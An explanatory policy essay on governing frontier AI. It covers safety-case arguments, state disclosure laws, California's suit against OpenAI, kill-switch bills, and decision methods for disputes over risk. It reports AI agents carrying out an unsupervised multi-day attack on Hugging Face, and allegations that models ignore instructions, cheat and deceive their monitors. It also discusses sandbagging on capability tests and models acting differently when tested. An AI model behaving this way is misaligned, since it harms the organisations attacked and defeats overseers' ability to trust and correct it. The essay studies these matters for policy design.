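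Joshua Clymer and colleagues divided the possible arguments for AI into four kinds in 2024, and each assumes something different about alignment:

| Argument | Example of evidence | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unable to cause a catastrophe | It fails a very hard hacking test | It isn't hiding its ability |
| Safeguards would stop it if it tried | Experts try to defeat the safeguards and fail | The model is no better at this than the experts and their tools |
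| It could cause a catastrophe but won't | It behaves well in many varied tests | It will behave the same way outside them |
| A trusted AI judges it to be safe | The adviser has a good record on questions that people can check | The adviser is itself aligned |

Suppose a hospital group wants to let an agent install security patches. If the agent can't write working attack code, the developer can argue that it is safe for that reason. The developer then has to show that the agent wasn't underperforming on purpose, perhaps by training it further on hacking and testing it again. A developer with a model like Astra can't use that argument, because the model can already write such code. That developer could argue instead that the agent's restricted login and outside monitoring would contain any misbehaviour, which requires no claim about the agent's aims. If the hospital group wants to give the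 agent full control of its network, the developer has to argue that the agent won't misuse that control.

As models become more capable and gain more access, developers have to use safety arguments that depend more on a theory of alignment. A regulator can require a safety case today without such a theory, but it may have to reject a safety case for an agent with full control because nobody can support the case's main assumption.

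### Disclosure and enforcement

Critics can fairly object that the state laws mostly require companies to publish and report information. SB 53 doesn't forbid developers from training or releasing a dangerous model. Its fines go up to $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that qualifies as a large developer. According to Morrison Foerster, New York's legislators cut their maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois chose the same maximums.

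Large developers must regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of the risks from using their models internally, a stage that Kapoor and Narayanan admit they overlooked. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The office's first anonymised report on incidents is due in January 2027.

The EU Code goes further by letting a signatory continue developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, the signatory must add safeguards and assess the model again, and it may have to withhold or recall the model. The signatory decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable, but it must give its reasons to the EU's AI Office.

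California has already gone beyond collecting documents. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses it of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both kinds of law long predate California's laws on frontier AI. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, which could cost it far more than a $1 million fine.

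Bonta doesn't need a theory of alignment to bring this case. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He blames the company's culture and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. Yet he also relies on evidence of misalignment, alleging that OpenAI's models ignore instructions, cheat and deceive their monitors. It is enough for his case that OpenAI knew about this behaviour, whatever caused it. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

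The suit also shows how disclosure can have legal consequences. Bonta says OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive, and a company that has to publish its safety rules gives prosecutors more promises to check. SB 53 separately prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Companies may respond by promising as little as possible, but the law still requires their frameworks to address a list of subjects, including how they protect unreleased models and respond to incidents.

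Bonta sued four months after the attack, too late to prevent it, and no court has yet ruled on his claims. If he wins, a judge could use the evidence from July alone to order OpenAI to isolate and monitor its tests. An order to stop training a model until it is safe would be much harder to write, because the judge would have to decide what evidence of safety to accept.

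## Whether targeted measures and extinction warnings compete

California, New York and Illinois put cyberattack and loss of control into one legal definition, but many AI campaigners think the two causes hinder each other. Critics of extinction warnings say the warnings draw attention away from harms that are already happening. Some people who fear extinction worry instead that modest safety measures use up the political will a stronger law would need, and let politicians feel they have dealt with AI.

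### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

*Big bang, low bar* criticises a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Britain's House of Lords similarly said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, such as cyberattacks, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

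*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the idea on 10,800 people. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' news items would differ in subject rather than tone. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. In the third experiment, they rated all three.

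The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Change in Study 1 or 2 | Change in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
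| Their impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant after adjustment for the number of hypotheses. The fall of 0.42, the only sign of distraction in the table, narrowly missed significance. Study 3, which had more participants, didn't replicate it. A calculation from that study's P value suggests that its result would be hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points.

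This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about present harms, but it is weaker evidence about policy. Study 3 was the researchers' own replication, and all the participants came from Prolific, which pays people to answer surveys. The immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi discuss are mostly bias, misinformation and job losses, rather than cyberattacks. More importantly, someone filling in a rating scale can worry about everything at once, but a legislature has limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention as open questions.

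People who think extinction warnings distract institutions from AI's present harms have to show how. One argument is that the warnings increase hype and investment, which then draw attention away from those harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's success attracted investment, which made people worry about extinction. Even if the warnings did increase investment, it wouldn't follow that this caused anyone to neglect present harms.

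### What gets the public's attention

Narayanan and Kapoor complain instead that the media give extinction more attention than better-grounded dangers. They start by noting that most people think little about AI. In Gallup polls, only about half a percent of Americans name AI or advancing technology as the most important issue. Far more express concern when a pollster asks about AI directly. In an Annenberg survey that Hendrix (2026) cites, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Politicians can safely neglect such an issue, because the people who want a law won't base their votes on it.

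Narayanan and Kapoor write that the agent intrusions revealed in the summer got a tiny fraction of the attention that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic got in September. Coxon said that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to Fortune (2026), his post passed 100 million views within days, although more senior people had been saying much the same since 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor offer some reasons for the difference. Hacks are in the news every day, and these did no known harm to ordinary people, whereas extinction is visceral. They add that the public was also learning that some AI executives thought disaster quite likely and were racing ahead anyway.

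The pair understand the temptation to raise the alarm, since sober warnings about pandemics drew little funding for years. But they think the extinction warnings, though sincere, are mistaken and bad for safety. They would prefer a safety movement broad enough to include people who worry about cyberattacks or pandemics but don't expect AI to kill everyone.

Their evidence shows that extinction gets more headlines than hacking, but not that it reduced coverage of hacking, because the intrusions had already received little coverage before Coxon resigned. His warning may even have helped by giving journalists a reason to go back to the summer's incidents.

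A broad movement could have trouble getting attention too. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that extinction messages have not produced sustained public engagement, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of the researchers work for organisations with an interest in how the public sees AI, and the study predates Coxon's post. If they are right, people need to see how even a concrete danger could affect them, and a flaw in a hospital's remote-access software may seem nearly as distant as extinction. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that safety advocates may have to give up some control of their message to benefit from public concern.

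The November elections don't necessarily contradict the Gallup figure. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But the question combined the two, and voters can care about an issue without ranking it first. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes) reports that about 33 of some 45 local ballot measures on data centres passed with restrictions. Voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so politicians can't infer much from those votes about concern over either hacking or extinction.

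### False assurance and displacement

A safety measure gives false assurance if people believe it has made them safer than it has. Proposals for a "kill switch", which would let a developer shut down a dangerous AI, attract this criticism most often. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that Bill Gates called a kill switch "not enough" and wants continuous automated monitoring. Stephen Casper told Mother Jones that he knew of no AI company that had publicly rehearsed an emergency shutdown, and that a kill switch couldn't stop a model that had copied itself to other servers. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told the magazine that only a substantial pause could bring the risk down to an acceptable level.

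Casper, Gates and Krueger give reasons to think that a kill switch is insufficient. Those reasons do not show that politicians would mistake it for a complete answer, and an official who has heard them is less likely to make that mistake.

Displacement means that a modest measure takes the place of a stronger one. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* describes something like this at a Washington event in October, where Representatives Brett Guthrie, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, both rejected a slowdown and supported a kill switch. Guthrie said China wouldn't stop, so Congress should ask "what's the immediate threat?" He wanted it to focus on specific risks such as cyberattack and bioterrorism. But since China was his reason for rejecting a slowdown, he would probably have rejected one even if nobody had proposed a kill switch.

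How much a campaigner should worry that a targeted law will displace a wider one depends on how much good the wider law would do. Suppose the targeted law does good worth 1, and the wider law would do good worth 20 but has only a 10% chance of passing. The targeted law is worth passing first unless it cuts that chance by more than five percentage points. Someone who thinks loss of control is much more likely might value the wider law at 200, in which case a cut of more than half a percentage point would outweigh the targeted law's benefit. Two people who agree on how much the targeted law would reduce the wider law's chance of passing can therefore still disagree about whether to support the targeted law.

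The targeted law might also raise the chance of further legislation. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that the hard part is getting AI onto the agenda, and that once a law exists, legislators can amend it to cover new threats. Max Tegmark, in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, would instead start by building political will for a ban on unsafe superintelligence and leave the legal wording until later. Both accounts of how politics works are plausible, but neither measures how one law affects the chances of the next.

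### Congress in 2026

Members of the US House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) sets out the terms of the first bill, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out those of the second.

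| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Main duty | Keep the ability to stop or shut down a system | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly independent audit |
| Emergency power | The Homeland Security Department may order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident | The Commerce Secretary may restrict a model's development, release or internal use if catastrophe is imminent |
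| Status at the end of November | In the House Homeland Security Committee | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a rewrite under way |

Both bills cover concrete dangers as well as loss of control. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the Kill Switch Act would let the government step in after a loss-of-control event, or after unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make "loss of control" a reportable incident even if nobody gets hurt, although its list of definitions doesn't define the phrase.

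The bills' supporters cited recent hacking to argue for these wide powers. Lieu said in August that Congress had to finish his bill that year because advanced models were "already doing" unauthorised hacks (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, told Mother Jones that the prospects for a safety bill had improved over the summer as policymakers learned of the cyber risks from Anthropic's Mythos-class models. But he said the urgency was still not enough to overcome partisan gridlock.

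The Hugging Face attack gave the sponsors of both bills a better argument, but they had started writing the bills before OpenAI disclosed it. The draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released in June.

Coxon's warning also had an effect in Congress. Sanger and Volz reported in September that, until that week, many lawmakers had thought about AI only because of public hostility to data centres. His resignation prompted a flurry of proposals, including one from Democrats for a select committee on AI. When asked whether he worried about AI causing human extinction, President Trump said he didn't. Senator Mark Warner told reporters that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce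 an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). By December, Lau and colleagues report, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select committee to protect their own jurisdiction. The bill to ban superintelligence was also stuck in committee, so neither extinction warnings nor hacking had produced a federal law.

The Kill Switch Act shows how false assurance could arise. It applies only to incidents outside structured testing and to systems that a company offers to others. As Broadband Breakfast notes, the Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. If Congress passed the bill unchanged and announced that it had dealt with rogue agents, the law might still not cover the incident that its sponsors cite. Legislators can close this gap without a theory of alignment, because they only need to know what happened in July.

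The FRONTIER Act could have displaced other measures through its wording rather than through a loss of political will. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers, and it was aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. It would also have made the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders the only way for any federal body to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe, which would be hard to reconcile with the shutdown power that Lieu wants to give Homeland Security.

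Trahan has since tried to fix part of this. On 19 November she released a summary of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues add that the new version would require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

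A bill that its supporters promoted with a story about hacking has widened to include one of the main concerns of people who fear loss of control. This is some evidence that concrete dangers can be a first step towards wider rules. But between July and November, Coxon resigned, the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slower pace, and the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Any of these might have influenced Trahan more than the hacking did. The bill may also lose its Republican co-author because of the wider version.

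The case also cannot show whether passing one law makes the next easier, because Congress had passed neither bill by the start of December. Lieu wants a vote on the Kill Switch Act before the session ends on 3 January, when he joins the leadership of the new Democratic majority in the House. If it passes, the way its supporters in Congress treat the next bill will show whether they think a kill switch is enough.

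## Designing policy when people disagree about the risk

A member of Congress who fears human extinction and a colleague who worries only about hacking could both vote for Lieu's bill. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein would call that an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do but disagree about why. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he explained that the parties to a legal dispute often agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it, but not on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they turn to something more specific.

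Suppose two advisers to a hospital group disagree about whether AI agents will ever deceive people to get their way. They can still agree that the agent that installs security patches shouldn't be able to delete the backups, because without backups nobody could restore the patient records. One adviser may be worried about accidental deletion and the other about deliberate sabotage, but they don't have to settle that before setting the agent's permissions.

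People can also agree on an abstraction while disagreeing about what it covers. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, gives freedom of speech and equality under the law as examples, and argues that such agreements are crucial to making a constitution. Life under an existing constitution depends more on agreement about particular doctrines and practices. Similarly, almost everybody agrees that AI should be safe, but an official with a repair budget needs agreement on particulars.

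### From constitutional law to AI

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI. The quarrel they had in mind was between scholars of near-term problems, such as biased algorithms, and scholars of long-term ones, such as AI that matches people at most tasks. They proposed that the two groups cooperate on a policy when two conditions hold:

1. The disagreement looks intractable, either because nobody is likely to settle it soon or because there isn't time to reason it through.
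2. The groups share a practical problem that needs urgent attention.

Stix and Maas give the example of norms about publishing AI research that people could misuse. Some researchers would support such norms to hinder criminals, and others because they fear where the open development of advanced AI will lead. Stix and Maas also suggest rules on military AI and measures against AI-generated disinformation.

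One argument from history is that experts have more influence when they unite. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems maintained broad agreement on concrete goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in 2003 and arguably lost influence over policy. These examples show that experts can influence policy without agreeing on everything, though a few chosen cases can't show that unity made the difference.

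The dispute over alignment seems to meet the first condition, intractability, because its forecasts are hard to test in advance. Whether it meets the second, urgency, depends on the policy. After the summer of 2026, few people would deny that hospital software needs urgent repair, but someone who wants proof of marginal risk could deny that a cap on training is urgent. Stix and Maas acknowledge that urgency and intractability are judgements that others may contest.

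Stix and Maas also admit that these agreements can be brittle. If people never discuss why they support a measure, they may not know when their agreement will end. An agreement reached too early can also cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to something better, so they regard such an agreement as a stopgap. A careless agreement may contain only a vague principle, such as that developers should ensure responsible AI. They consider this the worst outcome because it discourages debate about the principle without producing a policy. To avoid it, they recommend agreeing on something officials can carry out, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

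### What two opposed camps agreed on

*AI 2027* is a scenario by members of the AI Futures Project in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of that group and the *AI as Normal Technology* team looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. That November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) listed 11 points of agreement. In the list, "strong AGI" means AI that can do virtually everything as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply.

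| | Both sides agree that | They still differ on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI | Whether it might stop being normal somewhat earlier |
| 2 | Strong AGI within a decade would not be normal | Whether anyone could build it without slow feedback from real use |
| 3 | AI will probably soon match experts on most existing benchmarks | How much this reveals about real work |
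| 4 | AI may still fail at simple errands in 2029, and strong AGI probably won't arrive before then | When it will arrive: the *AI 2027* authors' median guesses run from 2030 to 2035, and the others don't expect it anytime soon |
| 5 | AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet | How much bigger |
| 6 | Alignment is unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other safeguards could control strong AGI |
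| 7 | Current AIs should not run critical systems by themselves | Little, though the *AI 2027* authors might allow it after rigorous proof of safety |
| 8 | Developers should disclose their safety measures and let independent auditors test their systems | Nothing stated |
| 9 | Governments need the expertise to follow AI development | Nothing stated |
| 10 | The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | Nothing stated |
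| 11 | Rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether AI that improves AI would cause an explosion of ability |

The sixth point matters most for this dispute. Both camps accept that alignment is unsolved and conclude that nobody should give an AI enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned. A hospital group can apply that rule to its patching agent today.

The agreement could break down as AIs become more capable. According to the joint statement in Asterisk, the *AI 2027* team thinks control methods help with weaker systems but expects them to fail as AIs become increasingly superhuman. The two camps can therefore support the same rules until one of them judges a model too capable for control to work. They haven't said how anyone would recognise that model, though they were working together on measurements that would help show which future is coming.

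The agreement is also more completely theorised than it looks, because the first five points are mostly shared forecasts. Both camps may support some of the policies partly because they expect similar things of the next few years. One forecast was that, until strong AGI, AI wouldn't be able to work by itself for long periods. Eight months later, hundreds of agents spent days attacking Hugging Face without anyone directing them. The policy points have held up better, since the attack gave both camps more reason to want audits and limits on what agents can access.

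The eighth point is close to a law, and several places have passed something like it, but some of the others would need a lot of work before a government could use them. Under the eleventh, for example, governments should be "on the lookout" for a secret burst of progress, but there is no guidance on what they should do if they find one. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) start from the more abstract claims that humanity needs conditions in which people keep meaningful agency alongside AI, and enough stability between rival powers to create those conditions. Almost anyone could accept both claims, but the concrete strategies are still to come.

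### A pause for different reasons

People can also agree on a drastic measure for different reasons. Stephen Casper, for example, said in an interview with Liron Shapira, host of *Doom Debates*, that he supports pausing AI. Shapira describes him as relatively unworried that a rogue superintelligence will wipe out humanity. Casper's main concern is that a handful of companies will have extremely powerful AI while the public becomes enfeebled, and he wants taxes and regulation to keep those companies in check.

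Casper puts the probability of doom at between 5% and 10%, and thinks that is high enough to be the main factor in deciding what work matters most. He told Shapira that some audiences see him as a total doomer and others as one of the least worried people in the room.

Casper and Lifland could therefore sign the same call for a pause, but they would disagree about how to use the pause. Lifland wants the time for alignment research. Casper would like to halt research on making superintelligent systems pursue their creators' goals. That fits his main worry, because a superintelligence that reliably obeyed a few companies would make those companies more powerful.

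They might also disagree about when to end the pause. Lifland's reasoning implies that it should last until people know how to build such systems safely. Someone who shares Casper's worry would also want to know who would control the systems. If a law required a pause without setting conditions for ending it, this disagreement would stay hidden until somebody proposed to restart, so the drafters would do better to include those conditions.

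### Choosing without agreed probabilities

People who can't agree on a policy may still agree on a method for choosing one. One such method is robust decision-making, which means looking for a choice that does tolerably well across many possible futures rather than the best choice for the most likely future. CFG's *AI preparedness*, a think tank report for European policymakers, takes this approach, testing policy options against five scenarios, including a race between the United States and China, a market dominated by a few companies, and international cooperation. The report recommends 20 options that perform well in all five.

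Another method is minimax regret. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice for the future that occurs. A planner works out the largest regret each choice could cause and picks the choice where it is smallest. The planner doesn't need to assign a probability to any of the futures.

In the invented example below, losses include damage from AI and the cost of the policy. Even if the risk of losing control is small, doing nothing results in a loss of 50 because criminals still attack hospitals.

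| Choice | Loss if loss-of-control risk is small | Loss if it is large | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50 | 100 | 80 |
| Targeted measures | 10 | 80 | 60 |
| Broad restriction | 60 | 20 | 50 |
| Targeted measures plus a ready power to restrict | 15 | 40 | 20 |

Targeted measures such as repairing hospital software are better than doing nothing whether or not the large risk materializes, so the case for them doesn't depend on how likely anyone thinks that risk is.

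Targeted measures have the lowest loss if the risk is small (10), and broad restriction has the lowest if the risk is large (20). The combined package's loss is 5 higher than the best choice's if the risk is small and 20 higher if it is large, so its largest regret is 20, compared with 50 for broad restriction. A planner who will tolerate any loss up to 50 would also choose the package, because every other choice has a loss above 50 in at least one of the two cases.

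Expected loss gives a similar answer over a wide range. If *p* is the probability that the risk is large, the expected losses are:

- targeted measures: 10 + 70*p*
- the combined package: 15 + 25*p*
- broad restriction: 60 − 40*p*

The package has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between 1/9 and 9/13 (about 0.11 and 0.69). An adviser who thinks the probability is 15% and one who thinks it is 65% can therefore choose the same policy. Someone who puts it at 3% should prefer targeted measures alone, and someone who puts it at 90% should prefer broad restriction.

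### When the power comes too late

The package does well only if the government uses its power in time. Suppose officials argue for months about whether the evidence is good enough, and by the time they act the damage is nearly as bad as if they had never had the power. The loss in the second future then rises from 40 to 75.

The package no longer has the lowest expected loss at any value of *p*. It beats targeted measures only when *p* is above 0.5, where broad restriction is better than both. Its maximum regret is 55, so broad restriction now has the smallest, at 50. The package stops having the smallest maximum regret once the loss passes 70, and once the loss reaches 74, no value of *p* gives it the lowest expected loss.

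Officials usually won't know in advance whether they will act in time. If losses of 40 and 75 are equally likely, the package still has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between about 0.18 and 0.55. Under minimax regret, broad restriction is the best choice instead, because the rule takes late action into account however unlikely it is.

Another odd feature of minimax regret is that adding a plan it rejects can change which of the other plans it recommends. In the case where the power always comes too late, suppose someone adds a reckless plan that would lose 0 if the risk is small and 200 if it is large. Nobody using this method would pick that plan, but it lowers the best available loss in the small-risk future from 10 to 0. This raises the largest regret of broad restriction to 60 and leaves that of the package at 55, so the recommendation switches to the package. Planners should therefore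 treat the method as a check on their reasoning and try it with different lists of choices.

The example also doesn't remove the disagreement about how bad a failure would be. If the harm from a loss of control would be 10,000 under every policy except broad restriction, restriction wins easily, even if the chance of that outcome is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor would also question the 20, since they doubt that a broad restriction would work. The example is most useful for showing that the value of a ready power depends heavily on how quickly somebody can use it.

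### Radical optionality

Charlie Bullock and Christoph Winter, of the Institute for Law & AI, have a detailed plan for preparing governments to act. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, advise governments to avoid overregulating now and to build up the ability to regulate competently if it becomes clear that they need to. The argument has four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that somebody will develop "transformative" AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
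2. There is profound uncertainty about what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, and how society should manage them.
3. A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments will take years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait for the technology to arrive.

None of these assumes anything about whether AI systems will be misaligned. The second makes the lack of a settled theory part of the reason to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect slower change, would probably doubt the first, but they already agree that governments need more expertise. Bullock (2026) made a less strict version of the case in the newsletter AI Frontiers, allowing about 15 years and arguing that even a small chance of transformative AI is enough reason to prepare.

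The measures fall into eight groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reports to government, including incident reports; public disclosures; later, independent audits |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees who report serious dangers, even if their company broke no law |
| Sharing information | Secure channels between agencies, companies and allied countries |
| Flexible rules | If-then rules; definitions that an agency can update |
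| Testing | A permanent and larger role for CAISI; support for independent evaluators |
| Security | Detailed voluntary standards for protecting models from theft |
| Hiring | Higher pay, faster recruitment, and a reserve of outside experts for emergencies |
| State laws | No federal ban on state AI rules until the federal government has decided on its own approach |

Many of these measures require little work from companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months.

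Flexible definitions matter because AI changes faster than legislation. The California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. California's legislature would have needed a new bill to change the $100 million threshold, whereas an agency could have updated it much sooner.

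The plan is "radical" because it calls for governments to be willing to commit almost unlimited money, effort and political capital. Its rationale is that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being useless, the remaining 5% would justify the cost a thousand times over. That may be right about money, but governments also need experts, who are scarce. A team that spends a year on a measure with a 5% chance of helping can't spend that year on one with a 50% chance, so governments still have to rank their options.

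Governments can also lose options by waiting. Winter and Bullock want better security for model weights because a government can't control how people use a model once a foreign power has stolen it. The same reasoning applies when a company publishes a model's weights. To keep the option of restricting a dangerous model, a government may therefore have to impose a restriction before anyone is sure that the model is dangerous. Such a restriction would be much more controversial than an email every few months.

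### Who benefits from waiting

A plan that puts off most restrictions suits AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, a podcast episode with Bullock, has a chapter on "industry convenience concerns". The essay itself reports that none of the affected companies objected to the basic idea of the Biden reporting rule, and that some leading companies have asked for audit requirements.

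A measure isn't bad just because companies like it. OpenAI's customers and its critics both gain if an auditor finds a fault before an agent does damage. The objection is stronger if the government builds its capacity and then never uses it, because companies would have escaped the prospect of binding rules by doing some paperwork. A reader of Bullock's newsletter article wrote that deciding when to exercise an option is harder than creating it. Winter and Bullock say that dire risks to public safety could make substantive regulation necessary, but they don't say exactly how a government would know when it had become necessary.

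Libertarians worry that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They also worry that a government could use control over AI to entrench itself or punish its opponents, so they left a large expansion of emergency powers off their list.

Winter and Bullock give the recent example of a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War over restrictions on how the department could use the company's AI. They write that the government appeared to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company for a lawful position in a contract negotiation. But they add that in a real emergency, people might want the government to be able to use similar powers, for example to force a company to change a dangerous model.

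In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball makes a similar objection to licensing. He argues that a single body that could approve AI models would have too much power over a technology with so many uses, and would face pressure from the industry and its opponents. He also doesn't think leaving everything to the market would work.

As one safeguard against abuse of power, Winter and Bullock suggest letting governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Officials would then need a reliable test of whether a model will refuse. A model that recognises the test might refuse during it and obey later, so the safeguard would depend partly on progress in alignment.

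Leaving out emergency powers reduces the risk of abuse but raises the risk of acting too late. If Congress has to pass a new law before anyone can restrict a model, the package may be closer to the example with a loss of 75 than the one with 40. Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, as Winter and Bullock point out when they argue against a ban on state rules. With the if-then rules on their list, lawmakers can limit both risks by granting a narrow power in advance and stating when an official may use it.

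### Writing the power down

Another hypothetical rule would let an official order a developer to cut a model off from the internet. Most of the disagreements in this section affect how a legislature should write it.

The rule needs a trigger, which might be a capability, like Karnofsky's tripwires, or an event, such as an agent breaking into another company. People who disagree about alignment can still check whether the trigger has been met. It also has to leave officials enough time to act. AISI estimated in February 2026 that hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months. If that rate holds and officials need 4.7 months to investigate and issue an order, they should set the trigger at half the level they consider dangerous. If they need 14 months, they should set it at about an eighth of that level.

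An early trigger will produce more false alarms. The legislature can allow for this by attaching a mildly disruptive step to the early trigger and a more disruptive one to a later trigger. For example, the law could require bringing in an outside evaluator within two weeks of the first trigger, and let the official order a disconnection only after the second.

Officials will learn about many triggers only if companies report incidents. A useful report covers agents' failed attempts to break out as well as their successful ones, because good security may stop agents that keep trying. It should also go to someone who can understand it. Winter and Bullock would send sensitive details privately to a federal agency, and think that state governments generally lack the means to handle them. The joint statement emphasises telling the public about safety incidents quickly. A law can do both by requiring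 a full report to the agency and a shorter public one.

Somebody must also have clear authority to act. Observer's *Why Clarity, Not Control, Will Define the Global Race to Govern A.I* (2026) describes what can happen without it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department suspended access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, within days of their release to a small group of organisations, and restored it three weeks later. The department used export controls and relied more on its own judgement than on any written AI law. This shows that the US government can act quickly, but no AI law specified beforehand what would lead to a suspension or end it.

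Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the episode convinced him that Washington needs a permanent body. He proposed one modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street under government supervision. Companies would submit models voluntarily at first, and review would later become a condition of entering the market. Whichever body has this role, the law should specify who decides, how quickly, and how a company can appeal. The two bills in Congress would give shutdown powers to different departments, which could delay action in an emergency.

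The person in charge must also be free to act on the evidence. Another reader of Bullock's article wrote that a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026 had ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence, and that this would make it harder to build an expert staff. An official whom the president can dismiss at will may hesitate to restrict a favoured company, or be too ready to restrict an unpopular one. A requirement to publish the evidence for each order would make either problem easier to spot.

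A review date forces officials to reconsider the rule even if nothing has gone wrong. They might find that models now routinely reach the trigger without causing harm, or that companies have found ways around it. Europe's experience suggests that the starting date matters too, since officials can't use a power in an emergency before it takes effect. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, but it has delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

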